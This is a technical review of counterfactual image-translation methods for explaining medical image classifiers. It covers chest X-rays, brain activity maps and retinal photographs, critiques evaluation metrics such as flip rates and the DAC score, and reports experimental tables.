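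Mertes and colleagues trained f on 10,403 X-rays and tested it on 2,972 others, of which it classified 91.7% correctly. They deliberately did not improve its accuracy further because they also wanted to explain mistakes. They translated the test images with a plain CycleGAN and with GANterfactual, and counted how often f's decision changed. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

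| Label of the real X-ray | Images | Flipped by plain CycleGAN | Flipped by GANterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,770 | 612 (34.58%) | 1,766 (99.77%) |
| Pneumonia | 1,202 | 510 (42.43%) | 1,048 (87.19%) |
| All | 2,972 | 1,122 (37.75%) | 2,814 (94.68%) |

The classifier f accepted fewer than four in ten of the plain CycleGAN's translations, compared with about nine in ten real images of the target class. The translations must therefore lack something that f uses, or contain something that makes f less likely to choose the target class. Mertes and colleagues had argued that an independent translator may change features that f ignores, but that can't be the whole reason for the low acceptance rate.

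The flip rate alone cannot distinguish between several possible explanations. The translator may have changed very little. It may have transferred class differences that f does not use, such as a larger heart, but not the opacity. The cycle loss also encourages the translator to leave faint traces of the original, and these may have kept f's decision the same. The discriminators may have contributed too. If they kept CycleGAN's patches of 70 by 70 pixels, each patch covered less than 2% of these 512 by 512 images, a small area for judging a diffuse opacity.

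The accuracy scores that Mertes and colleagues report imply that f recognises only about 88% of real pneumonia X-rays, yet it classified nearly every artificial one as pneumonia. Either exaggerated opacity or a faint pattern tuned to f would explain the difference. The published examples show visible changes in opacity, and in the user study people who saw the translated images predicted f's decisions better than people who saw heatmaps. This suggests that the visible changes carry information about f, but the images could also contain a hidden pattern.

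### Brain activity maps

*Counterfactual Explanation of Brain Activity Classifiers Using Image-To-Image Transfer* (Matsui, Taki and colleagues, 2022) reports such a pattern. Its images are functional MRI maps of brain activity, flattened to 50 by 140 pixels. Each shows one person's activity during one of seven tasks, such as gambling, moving parts of the body or judging emotional faces. The classifier identifies the task, and it was right on 478 of the 518 maps (92%) kept out of its training.

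StarGAN was the natural choice for seven classes. Matsui and colleagues kept its losses, including the reconstruction loss with its weight of 10, and added the cross-entropy of f with weight 1. This cross-entropy is −log of the score that f gives the target class. When they translated all 518 maps into each of the seven classes, f assigned the target class to every translation for six classes and to 512 of 518 (98.8%) for the movement task.

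They then tested how much of each change was needed to make f predict the target class. They set the pixels with the lowest values in the difference map to zero, added the rest back to the real map and ran f again. The target was a random wrong class for correctly classified maps and the true class for misclassified maps.

| Part of the difference map set to zero | Correctly classified maps flipped (of 478) | Misclassified maps corrected (of 40) |
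|---|---|---|
| None | 476 (99.6%) | 40 (100%) |
| Lowest 20% | 470 (98.3%) | 40 (100%) |
| Lowest 40% | 327 (68.4%) | 39 (97.5%) |
| Lowest 60% | 125 (26.2%) | 38 (95.0%) |
| Lowest 80% | 9 (1.9%) | 24 (60.0%) |
| Control | 4 (0.8%) | 2 (5.0%) |

Matsui and colleagues conclude that the changes are robust, but this is only partly true for correctly classified maps, where removing 40% of the pixels already undid about a third of the flips. They also describe the cut-off in terms of pixel values rather than absolute values. Taken literally, this removes the strongest decreases in activity first, rather than the smallest changes.

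Misclassified maps needed much less, probably because most of them lay close to the decision boundary and the translator was moving them towards their correct class.

The control replaced the difference map with the difference between the average maps of the two classes, scaled by the best factor between 0 and 5. It almost never changed the decision, which shows that the translator does something other than add the average class difference. The comparison still favors the translator, because training had tuned it to f, while only the scale of the control could be adjusted. Using the same StarGAN without the classifier loss as the control would have been a stricter test.

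The method can suggest why f misclassified a map. For example, f assigned one map from the emotion task to the social judgement task. The difference map showed that more activity at the back of the brain, in areas that process basic visual information, would have helped correct the decision. Matsui and colleagues suspect that f had learned a bias in the data. The emotion task used pictures, so f could have used visual activity that has little to do with emotion as a shortcut for identifying the task. Confirming this would require changing activity only in those areas and running f again.

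The pattern appeared when they translated maps repeatedly towards the same class, up to eight times. This sometimes produced a fine texture that was hard to see in the original. For 12 maps, they isolated the texture by subtracting the third image in the series from the eighth. They then added each texture to the real maps in the validation set, which looked almost the same afterwards. On average, f assigned 55.0% of the altered maps to the texture's class, compared with 14.3% expected by chance. The standard deviation between textures was 26.1 points.

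f relies on this texture, as reliance is defined here, because adding the texture alone changes the output. Matsui and colleagues doubt that the texture has any biological meaning and connect it with the classifier's vulnerability to adversarial perturbations. The near-perfect flip rates come from a single translation, but the texture came from later rounds, so it is unclear how much the texture contributed to those rates.

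### Should the translator have access to f?

Mertes and colleagues argue that a translator that does not use the classifier f cannot explain it. Such a translator converts images between the classes of a dataset, so its images would explain f only if f were perfect and used every feature that defines a class. Narayanaswamy and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that the CycleGAN must never interact with the classifier because it could then write class information directly into its images. They cite the hidden signals that Chu and colleagues found in CycleGAN's translations.

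Mertes and colleagues are right about the images on their own, since an independent translator would produce the same images whichever classifier f was. But the images can be used to test f, for example by adding the letter and leaving the lungs unchanged. Such a test shows how f behaves, even though f had no part in making the images. This approach can only test features that the translator changes. In the chest X-ray experiment, the plain CycleGAN evidently failed to transfer much of what f used, so no later test on those images could have recovered it.

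The worry of Narayanaswamy and colleagues follows from the losses. In GANterfactual the cycle loss has ten times the weight of the classifier loss, so training heavily penalizes visible changes that H cannot undo exactly, but barely penalizes a faint pattern that f happens to respond to. Only the adversarial loss favors images that look like pneumonia, and a translator can keep that loss low by adding a moderate opacity, while the pattern produces the rest of the change in f's output.

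Zhao had already reported that the classifier loss did not produce adversarial examples. Zhao suggests that this is because the GAN keeps its output close to natural images and the discriminator makes f harder to fool. Neither explanation is a test of the claim, and CycleGAN's discriminators had failed to detect its hidden signals. The texture in the brain maps is better evidence, and it supports Narayanaswamy and colleagues.

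Diffusion models have the same weakness. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes guiding a diffusion model with several classifiers. For some of them, the images changed the classifier's decision but did not really come to resemble the new class. For a classifier built on self-supervised features, which are learned without labels, only about 45% of the counterfactuals were valid.

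Still, "necessary" is too strong. Keeping f out of training removes the pressure to fool f, but it doesn't remove shortcuts such as the letter, or the hidden signals, which might affect f by accident. The disagreement comes partly from different aims. Narayanaswamy and colleagues wanted to discover what in a retina indicates disease. A texture that only f responds to is useless for that purpose, but it is a finding for someone auditing f, provided they notice it.

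### Scoring with a second classifier

One way to detect adversarial changes is to run the translated images through another classifier. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) defines an oracle score, the percentage of counterfactual images that both f and a separately trained classifier, the oracle, assign to the target class. The idea is that tiny adversarial changes tend to work only on the network they were made for, while real opacity should lead any competent pneumonia classifier to predict pneumonia. In the paper's experiments, realistic counterfactuals scored higher than tiny adversarial-like changes.

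Each combination of answers suggests a different reading:

| f accepts the image | Second classifier accepts it | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The image shows real features of the target class, or a shortcut that both classifiers use |
| Yes | No | Adversarial perturbation, or a feature that only f relies on |
| No | Yes | The translator changed class differences that f ignores |
| No | No | The translation failed |

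The last two rows would help explain the plain CycleGAN's 37.75%. If a second pneumonia classifier had accepted most of the images that f rejected, the translator would have been adding real signs of pneumonia that f did not respond to. If the second classifier had rejected them too, the translations were probably poor.

*On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* itself warns that the score may reveal more about the oracle than about f. If f relies on the letter and the oracle does not, the oracle will reject an image with the letter added, even though the image is an accurate counterfactual for f. Agreement between f and the oracle can also mislead, because two classifiers trained on the same hospital's images may share a shortcut, and some adversarial perturbations carry over from one network to another. Using several oracles with different architectures, trained on images from a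 different hospital, would reduce both risks. Features that people can define, such as opacity, are also worth measuring directly.

### Comparisons from 2026

Arudkar, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Morphometric Explanations for Deep Learning Based Neuroimaging Classifiers*, kept the classifier loss but restricted what the translator can change. Their model, based on StarGAN, can only stretch and compress a brain scan smoothly, so it can't add texture. They compared it with a version that can change the brightness of every voxel (a pixel in three dimensions). The classifier distinguishes people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people with 77.9% accuracy.

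Both versions flipped at least 98.5% of the decisions in each direction, so the flip rate is no reason to prefer an explanation by shape over one by brightness. But the unrestricted version made much smaller changes, altering brightness by about 0.06% of the full range on average, roughly a fifteenth as much as the shape-only version. Some gap is expected, because moving an edge changes many voxels at once. An average change that small could come from either a concentrated local edit or a faint pattern across the whole brain.

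Arudkar and colleagues also tested the changes region by region. When they kept only the deformation in the region that contains the midbrain, the classification still flipped for 93.2% of healthy scans and 99.2% of Parkinson's scans. Removing the deformation from any single region cancelled at most 4.2% of the flips. Deforming the midbrain region is therefore sufficient but not necessary to flip the classification. Three other regions were each sufficient for more than half of the Parkinson's scans.

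To check the method against known answers, they trained a second classifier on scans with an artificial disease, either shrunken white matter in the cerebellum or a deformed ventricle. The average changes appeared in the right places. But when the translator turned healthy scains into diseased ones, the average map showed only one of the two signs. One sign is enough to change the classifier's decision, so the classifier loss does not push the translator to add the other.

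Restricting the translator to changes in shape can also hide what f relies on. All the Parkinson's patients came from one research project, while most of the healthy people in the training set came from two others. If f relied on differences in brightness between the projects' scanners, the translator could not show this, and it might still flip every decision by changing shape.

In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) return to a generator trained without f. It separates what the two sets of images have in common from what is specific to each, and swaps only the specific part. They compared it on brain scans with diffusion methods, including ACE, the adversarial method of Jeanneret and colleagues. Their generator flipped 95.3% of decisions when adding tumours and 91.4% when removing them, compared with 97.7% and 89.5% for ACE. A generator trained without f can evidently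 reach a high flip rate, at least when the class difference is as obvious as a tumour.

Their images were also closer to real ones as a group, but they differed more from their originals. The average pixel change was 0.021 for added tumours, against 0.003 for ACE. This would be expected if a generator without f transfers the whole class difference, while one guided by f stops once f predicts the target class. The comparison cannot confirm this explanation, because the methods also use different types of generator.

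He and Gori count it as an advantage that their method is less sensitive to the classifier's biases, such as its use of shortcuts. This is an advantage for producing realistic images of disease, but an explanation of f should include those biases.

Kelly and colleagues avoid the choice by using no generator. For each image that f classifies as diseased, they first find a smallest set of pixels that is enough for that decision when all other pixels are blanked out. To change the classification of a healthy image, they find the most similar diseased image and take the brightness values from its set. They then shift the pixels in a small rectangle of the healthy image towards those values, step by step, until f's decision changes. If it does not change, they try a larger rectangle. Every edit can be traced to evidence that f has used before. But the method transfers the brightness values but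 not their arrangement, so it loses texture and shape, and it does not require the edited patch to look like disease.

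## From a pair of images to an attribution

Once a translator has produced a counterfactual image that f accepts, the simplest way to compare it with the real image is to subtract one from the other. The resulting difference map shows how much the translator changed each pixel. An attribution instead assigns each pixel the part of the change in f's score that it accounts for, and can disagree badly with the difference map.

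Suppose an image has only three pixels. The pneumonia score rises by 0.01 for each level of brightness in pixel 1 and by 0.02 for each level in pixel 3, and it does not depend on pixel 2. The translator brightens pixels 1 and 2 and does not change pixel 3.

| Pixel | Change made by the translator | Effect on the score per level | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 levels | 0.01 | 0.60 |
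| 2 | 100 levels | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 levels | 0.02 | 0 |

The difference map marks pixel 2 most strongly, although f does not depend on it. A map of f's sensitivity would mark pixel 3, which did not change. Only the product of the two columns shows that the whole increase of 0.60 came from pixel 1.

A difference map can still accurately show how two classes differ, as the tumour maps of Zia and colleagues do. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) reports a similar result on synthetic images, where the translator's change map had a 91.4% overlap with the correct region. An older GAN method scored 87.2% and left visible noise in its maps.

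### The counterfactual as a baseline

In a real network, the effect of one pixel depends on the other pixels and on how far the change has already gone. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to deal with this. The method moves gradually from a baseline image to the image under study and adds up f's sensitivity to each pixel along the way. The baseline stands for the absence of evidence, and Sundararajan et al. recommend a black image for object recognition.

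Eckstein and colleagues use the other image of the pair instead. Let x_R be the real image, x_C its counterfactual, and f_B the score for the target class B. The attribution of pixel k is

$$a_k=(x_C-x_R)_k\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_B\bigl(x_R+\alpha(x_C-x_R)\bigr)}{\partial x_k}\,d\alpha$$

The image inside the integral is the real one at α = 0, the counterfactual at α = 1, and an even blend of the two at α = 0.5. The derivative measures how strongly f_B responds to pixel k at each stage. The integral averages those responses, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. In practice, a sum over steps approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough.

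A pixel gets zero attribution if the translator did not change it, because the first factor is zero, or if it never affects f, because the integral is zero. The attributions of all pixels add up to f_B(x_C) − f_B(x_R), the full change in the score. A difference map also gives zero to unchanged pixels, but it lacks the other two properties.

Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-variable function to show why a single gradient is not enough. The function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so a method that uses only that gradient attributes none of the output of 1 to the input. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the change in input, 2, gives the correct total of 1. A classifier's scores flatten in much the same way as its confidence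 nears 100%.

Integrated Gradients can give zero credit to a feature that f relies on. One example is a function that returns the smaller of two values, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The first value is the smaller one all along the path, so it gets all the credit. But setting only the second value back to 0 would drop the output from 1 to 0, so the function relies on both values by the definition used here. Sundararajan and colleagues mention another method that gives each value half the credit, and they call the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective.

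Black baselines fail more obviously when the evidence is dark. The first factor in the formula is then zero, so the pixel gets no credit however much f depends on it. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pressure recordings from the oesophagus, where disease can appear as missing pressure and therefore as low values. A counterfactual of the healthy class fills in the missing pressure, so the first factor is no longer zero there.

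The test covered three kinds of medical image and measured the share of each map that fell outside the annotated area of disease. The counterfactuals in the table come from a variational autoencoder, a generator that compresses an image to a short code and rebuilds it. The classifier guides the changes to the code.

| Share of the map outside the annotated disease | Oesophageal pressure | Chest X-rays | Brain MRI |
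|---|---|---|---|
| Difference map | 87% | 97% | 89% |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Integrated Gradients, counterfactual baseline | 72% | 88% | 61% |

On the brain scans, most of the improvement came from replacing the difference map with Integrated Gradients, and the better baseline added only four points. A diffusion model that never used the classifier gave similar results, with 75%, 85% and 60% outside the annotated area, so the benefit does not depend on giving the generator access to f. Even the best maps placed most of their weight outside the diseased area. That weight could be noise, or it could correctly show what the classifier uses.

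Geiger and colleagues also prove a bound on the attribution error caused by an imperfect counterfactual. Their ideal baseline differs from the input only in the pixels responsible for the prediction. Under smoothness assumptions about f, the error is at most a constant times the distance between the baseline used and this ideal one. This is a worst-case bound, so a closer baseline can still give a worse map in a particular case. To check whether maps tend to worsen with distance, they implanted tumour-shaped objects in healthy brain scans, so the untouched scans were exact counterfactuals. The maps got gradually worse as the baseline moved away from the untouched scans.

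Eckstein and colleagues made the same substitution in other attribution methods, for five in total. DeepLift compares each neuron's activity for the image with its activity for a reference image and passes the differences back through the network to the pixels. The counterfactual pair supplies both images. Grad-CAM normally weights the activity in a late layer by its effect on the score, but the new version weights the change in activity between the two images. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that coarse map by a finer one computed from gradients. Input times gradient, the simplest method, multiplies each pixel's change by a single gradient taken at the counterfactual, so it has the flat-score problem that Integrated Gradients was designed to avoid.

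### Hybrid images and the smallest mask

An attribution map ranks the pixels, and the ranking may be wrong. Eckstein and colleagues test it by putting part of the real image back. They start from the pairs that passed their 0.8 filter. They then choose a threshold and mark every pixel whose attribution exceeds it. The marked pixels form the mask m, with the value 1 inside and 0 outside, and the hybrid image is

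$$x_H=m\cdot x_R+(1-m)\cdot x_C$$

The hybrid x_H shows the real image inside the mask and the counterfactual x_C everywhere else. If the map highlights the regions that affect the decision of the classifier f, a small mask should be enough to restore the original decision. The restored score is f_A(x_H) − f_A(x_C), where f_A is the score for the original class A. Lowering the threshold enlarges the mask, so one map yields a series of hybrids.

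Eckstein and colleagues pick one mask from the series by minimising its size, as a fraction of the image, minus the restored score:

$$m_{\min}=\arg\min_m\ |m|-\bigl(f_A(x_H)-f_A(x_C)\bigr)$$

Say that x_R is a healthy X-ray and that its pneumonia counterfactual scores 0.05 for "healthy". Three masks taken from the attribution map give these made-up results:

| Mask size | Score of the hybrid for "healthy" | Restored score | Size minus restored score |
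|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.50 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.75 |
| 20% | 0.93 | 0.88 | −0.68 |

The rule picks the 10% mask because going from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the mask's size and 0.30 to the score, while doubling the mask again adds 0.10 to its size and only 0.03 to the score.

The rule treats one per cent of the image as equivalent to 0.01 of the score, and there is no deep reason for that weighting. It hardly matters in this example, because the 10% mask would be chosen at any weight between 0.3 and 6 times the one in the formula. With a flatter curve, the choice could easily depend on the weight. The mask is also minimal only among those this map can produce, so another map might produce a smaller mask with the same effect.

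Before copying, Eckstein and colleagues smooth the mask to reduce artefacts. A closing operation with a 10-pixel window fills small gaps between marked pixels, and a Gaussian blur of 11 pixels softens the edges. On an image 128 pixels wide and high, 64 marked pixels spaced eight pixels apart in a square grid make up 0.4% of the image, but closing turns them into a solid square that covers about 20%. The restored score then belongs to the whole square, including thousands of pixels that the attribution map ranked low. Near the blurred edge, the hybrid is a mixture of both images. A broad mask therefore doesn't show whether restoring the score required a broad region or whether smoothing created one from a few scattered points. Publishing the mask before and after smoothing would let readers distinguish the two.

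### The DAC score

A single mask depends on how heavily its area is penalized, so Eckstein and colleagues compare attribution methods over all mask sizes. They plot the restored score against mask size from 0 to 1. The area under this curve is the DAC score, named after *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*. They average it over all images and all pairs of classes.

For the X-ray above, suppose the real image scores 0.98, so that copying back all of it restores 0.93. Joining the points with straight lines gives the area:

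| Range of mask sizes | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5% | 0.014 |
| 5% to 10% | 0.035 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.087 |
| 20% to 100% | 0.724 |
| Total | 0.86 |

The total is hard to interpret without two reference points. If a tiny mask restored everything at once, the score would be close to 0.93 here, not 1, because full restoration only reaches 0.93. Random maps score between 0.41 and 0.54 in the experiments, because any mask brings back the original decision once it is large enough.

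Most of the area under the curve also comes from masks far larger than anyone would show as an explanation. A second method that needed masks twice as large (10%, 20% and 40%) to reach the same values would still score 0.81, compared with 0.86 for the first. A reader who wants small regions learns more from the left end of the curve than from the total.

### Results on four datasets

The 2021 experiments used handwritten digits, electron microscope images of fly synapses, and two artificial sets of simple shapes, Disc-A and Disc-B. In Disc-A, the class depends on whether the number of triangles is odd or even. In Disc-B, each image contains two of three shapes, and the class is the missing one. The synapse images are divided into six classes by the neurotransmitter the synapse releases. A network can recognise the neurotransmitter from the image, but human experts cannot.

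The digits alone took 45 CycleGANs, and training all 64 took about 320 days of computing on a single graphics card.

The first number in each table cell is the DAC score of the ordinary method, which uses only the real image or a black baseline. The second is the score of the same method with the counterfactual. The classifier is a VGG network, a standard convolutional design.

| Method | Digits | Synapses | Disc-A | Disc-B |
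|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.77 / 0.83 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.90 | 0.48 / 0.91 |
| DeepLift | 0.79 / 0.84 | 0.43 / 0.79 | 0.70 / 0.90 | 0.51 / 0.91 |
| Input times gradient | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.65 | 0.72 / 0.88 | 0.60 / 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 / 0.73 | 0.28 / 0.62 | 0.43 / 0.95 | 0.80 / 0.95 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.56 / 0.78 | 0.52 / 0.65 | 0.48 / 0.79 | 0.79 / 0.88 |
| Difference map | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
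| Random map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The counterfactual improved every method on every dataset. On synapses, DeepLift went from 0.43, hardly better than random, to 0.79, the best result there.

But the comparison is biased against the ordinary methods. Copying back a pixel that is identical in both images doesn't change the hybrid but still adds to the mask size. A heatmap made from only the real image has no information about which pixels the translator left unchanged. If f relies on two parts of an image and the translator changed only one, a heatmap that correctly marks both is penalized for marking the unchanged part.

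The difference map is a fairer baseline because it uses the same pair of images but no information about f. It beat every ordinary method on all four datasets. On digits it tied for first with the new DeepLift, and on the artificial shapes only Grad-CAM with the counterfactual did better. Most of the improvement on these three datasets therefore comes from having the pair, and attribution adds little. The translator changed few pixels in these datasets, and nearly all of those changes affected f's output.

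The exception is the synapse dataset, where attribution raised the best score by 0.16 over the plain difference map's 0.63. Eckstein and colleagues point out that the size of an intensity change does not generally match its importance, and the problem is worst in these textured images. But Grad-CAM with the counterfactual scored 0.62, slightly below the difference map, and two other methods beat the difference map by only 0.02. The evidence for adding attribution to the image pair comes mainly from DeepLift and Integrated Gradients on this one dataset.

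Results with a second classifier design, a ResNet, support the same conclusion. On digits, the difference map scored highest at 0.83, ahead of Integrated Gradients with the counterfactual at 0.82. On Disc-B, the two tied at 0.98. Grad-CAM with the counterfactual scored only 0.44 on digits, below the random map's 0.46. One likely reason is that Grad-CAM usually takes its map from the last layer, where this ResNet shrinks a digit to a single position, so the map cannot rank pixels. There are no ResNet results for Disc-A, because the networks never learned to tell odd from even, or for synapses, because Eckstein and colleagues did not train one. The dataset on which attribution helped most therefore has results for only one classifier.

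*Discriminative Attribution from Paired Images* (Eckstein, Bukhari and colleagues, 2022), the workshop version, extended the tests to six datasets and reported better results than similar counterfactual methods. The code page, *DAPI*, lists the new image pairs as horses and zebras, apples and oranges, and summer and winter. The page also includes a comparison with the method of Goyal and colleagues (2019), which swaps features between two real images instead of generating a counterfactual. Funke Lab's *QuAC* (2024) continues this work.

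The 2021 scores all come from pairs that passed the 0.8 filter. Because f's scores add up to 1, the counterfactual in such a pair scores at most 0.2 for the original class, so the hybrids have a large drop in that score to reverse. The averages also exclude every image that the translator could not flip, which Eckstein and colleagues acknowledge as a bias. The filter also makes comparisons between classifiers less reliable, because different translations may pass it for a VGG network and a ResNet, leaving them with different test images. Comparisons of attribution methods on one classifier are more reliable because every method is tested on the same pairs.

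### Hybrids that look like no real image

Older tests of heatmaps blank out the highlighted pixels and measure how far the classifier's score falls. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that the score might fall simply because the altered image is unlike any the network was trained on. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that these tests are often poor at separating valid attribution maps from random ones.

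A hybrid disrupts an image less than a black patch does, because both source images are realistic and show the same chest in the same position, so the ribs should line up. But a hybrid may join half of a clear lung to half of a cloudy one, creating a border that no real X-ray contains. If f responds to that border, the restored score is partly an artefact.

Geiger and colleagues had this problem with pixel replacement. They deleted everything outside the annotated disease from an attribution map, so that it contained no false marks. Replacing the highest-ranked pixels should then have lowered f's confidence quickly, but it did not do so reliably on any of their three datasets. The results also changed with the replacement values. The experiment could not distinguish whether f was using information outside the annotated area or the unnatural images were distorting its output. *Faithful Faithfulness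 Evaluations* (2026) adds that the results of such tests depend on how finely one divides the image and on whether one tracks the score of the predicted class or the true class.

Hybrids take their replacement values from the translator, which is more sensible than using black or grey but makes the test depend on the quality of the translation. It is somewhat reassuring that random maps scored 0.41 on synapses while the best method scored 0.79, so patching two images together does not restore the decision by itself. A closer check would repeat the copy with sharper and softer edges and with the mask moved a few pixels. If f's output changes a lot with the edge, part of the effect comes from the border.

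### Regions that are enough but not necessary

Suppose the 10% mask covers the lower left lung. Restoring that region brings back the decision "healthy", so the region is sufficient when the rest of the image comes from the counterfactual. Other regions might also have been sufficient. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes photographs in which a small patch is sufficient for the classifier to recognise the object, yet removing the patch does not lower the classifier's confidence, because the rest of the photograph contains other evidence. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) therefore divides each image into 49 patches and searches for several small combinations that are each sufficient.

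The limitation extends beyond images. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that counterfactual tests of neural networks systematically miss causes when several could each produce the effect alone. To test for this directly with hybrids, one can reverse the usual operation and copy the masked region of the *counterfactual* into the real X-ray. If f still classifies the image as "healthy", the healthy appearance of that region is not necessary for the result, because the rest of the image is enough. One can then exclude the first mask and search for another.

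Larger masks are not always better, either. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) describes a classifier that recognised a ladybug from a small set of pixels in a photograph. Adding 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed its answer to "newt", although it labelled the complete photograph correctly. The curve behind a DAC score can therefore dip as the mask grows, and the rule for choosing a mask may pick a peak that arose by chance. This is less likely if slightly smaller and slightly larger masks give similar results.

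The restored score also doesn't show how the network arrived at it. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that tests of this type measure only input and output, so the network may reach the same score for a partial image through a different internal computation than it used for the original. Reliance as defined here depends only on input and output, but finding out which internal features produced the decision also requires examining the network's layers.

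### Differences without a location

On Disc-A, a mask can be correct without revealing the rule that f learned, which concerns the number of triangles in the whole image. If the translator removes one triangle out of four, f should change its answer from "even" to "odd". Copying the triangle back restores "even", and the mask will surround that triangle. Grad-CAM with the counterfactual scored 0.95 on this dataset. But removing any of the other three triangles would have had the same effect, and the mask shows only where the translator made its change.

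A change of overall tone is harder still to attribute. Suppose f decides by average brightness, and the translator darkens every pixel by the same amount. If the restored score grows in proportion to the mask, from 0 with an empty mask to 0.90 with the full image, then a mask of size |m| restores 0.9|m|. The quantity to minimise is |m| − 0.9|m| = 0.1|m|, which is smallest when the mask is empty, so the rule returns no explanation even though f relies entirely on brightness. The DAC score is 0.45, about what random maps get on handwritten digits, and a reader could easily blame the attribution method for the low score.

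Random masks can help distinguish the two situations. If a random mask restores the score as fast as the best attribution map does, the evidence is probably spread across the image. One can then test the suspected property directly, without a mask, for instance by raising the counterfactual's average brightness to that of the real image and running f again.

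## Retinal images: from repeated translation to measured features

In 2020, Narayanaswamy and colleagues were trying to explain how a network could recognise an eye disease from photographs far more accurately than specialists could. In images from an independent CycleGAN, they noticed a slight brightening at the centre of the retina, a diffuse change of the kind that masks handle badly. They tested this observation by measuring colours in real photographs.

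### Same photographs, different labels

Diabetic macular edema is a swelling at the centre of the retina and a major cause of vision loss in people with diabetes. Doctors confirm it with optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that shows the layers of the retina in depth and lets them measure its thickness. OCT is too expensive for most screening programmes, which rely on fundus photographs, flat colour pictures of the back of the eye. Graders search these for hard exudates, yellow fatty deposits that often accompany the swelling but are a poor guide to it. *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs* (Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues, 2020) cites one study in which only 42% of patients with deposits had edema on OCT, and another in which a third of eyes with edema had no deposits in the photograph.

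Varadarajan and colleagues trained a network on 6,039 photographs from a hospital in Bangkok, using labels from OCT scans of the same eyes. On 1,033 other photographs, it detected edema in 85% of the eyes that had it and correctly ruled it out in 80% of the rest. Three retinal specialists detected 82% to 85% of the cases but correctly ruled out edema in only 45% to 50% of the other eyes. On photographs from the United States, taken with a different camera, both the network and human graders detected fewer than 60% of cases, but the network produced fewer false positives than the graders.

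Narayanaswamy and colleagues wanted to explain why two networks with the same architecture and training photographs performed differently. One was trained on OCT labels, the other on labels from experts who had seen only the photographs. The usual score for such networks is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a classifier scores a random eye with the disease higher than a random eye without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was about 0.85 with OCT labels and 0.74 with the experts' labels. Since only the labels differed, the photographs must contain some sign of edema that the experts were not using.

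To find where in the photographs this information was, Varadarajan and colleagues cut out circles of various sizes and trained a new network on each size. They centred the circles on either the fovea, the dark spot of sharpest vision, or the optic disc, the bright area where the nerve leaves the eye. Around the fovea, a radius of a quarter of the optic disc's width was enough for an AUC of 0.75, and a radius of one disc width gave more than 0.85, about as good as the whole photograph. Circles centred on the optic disc needed a radius of 2.5 disc widths to exceed 0.8, which is roughly far enough to include the fovea. Because each crop had its own network, these results show where the information is in the photographs but not where the original network gets it.

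For that, Narayanaswamy and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the two original networks. In the three examples they published, the heatmaps for the network trained on OCT labels centred on the fovea, while the other network's heatmaps followed the yellow deposits. What the first network detected at the fovea was still unknown.

### Translating the same photograph four times

Narayanaswamy and colleagues then trained a CycleGAN on photographs with and without edema. They gave its translators a direct path from each input pixel to the output, making it easy to copy whatever did not need to change. They trained the CycleGAN without the classifier f, here the network trained on OCT labels.

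As before, let G be the translator that adds the disease and H the one that removes it. A single pass changed the photographs only slightly, so they fed each output back into the same translator, up to four times. After each pass, f scored 200 photographs, about half from each class. If translation swapped the two classes perfectly, f would rank them in reverse, and the original AUC of 0.804 would become 1 − 0.804 = 0.196.

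| Passes through the translator | AUC, using the original labels | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.804 | 0.746–0.862 |
| 1 | 0.374 | 0.294–0.450 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.139–0.241 |
| 3 | 0.130 | 0.087–0.186 |
| 4 | 0.106 | 0.060–0.156 |

As expected, G consistently added yellow deposits and H removed them. G also consistently brightened the area around the fovea, and H darkened it. People could see this change in brightness only after several passes, and most easily in an animation. Narayanaswamy and colleagues write that one pass already seems enough to make f predict the opposite class. This somewhat overstates the result, because an AUC of 0.374 means that f ranked about 63% of pairs in reverse, while a perfect exchange would give 80%.

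Narayanaswamy and colleagues suggest a physical cause. A healthy retina dips at the fovea, and swelling alters the dip, which may change how the surface reflects light. They say this explanation needs more testing with pairs of photographs and OCT scans. Their dataset had 7,072 such pairs, so a first check could probably use the same data to test whether the brightness of the fovea varies with its measured thickness.

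Repeated translation may enlarge a real difference between eyes with and without edema, or an artifact of the translator. If G were perfect, its first output would already look like an eye with edema, and a second pass should change nothing. The identity loss trains a translator to leave such images unchanged, but the objective in this study did not include it. During training, G received real photographs without edema and H's imitations of them, never its own output. A further pass can therefore enlarge a change because the previous pass changed the image too little, or because G makes much the same change to any photograph.

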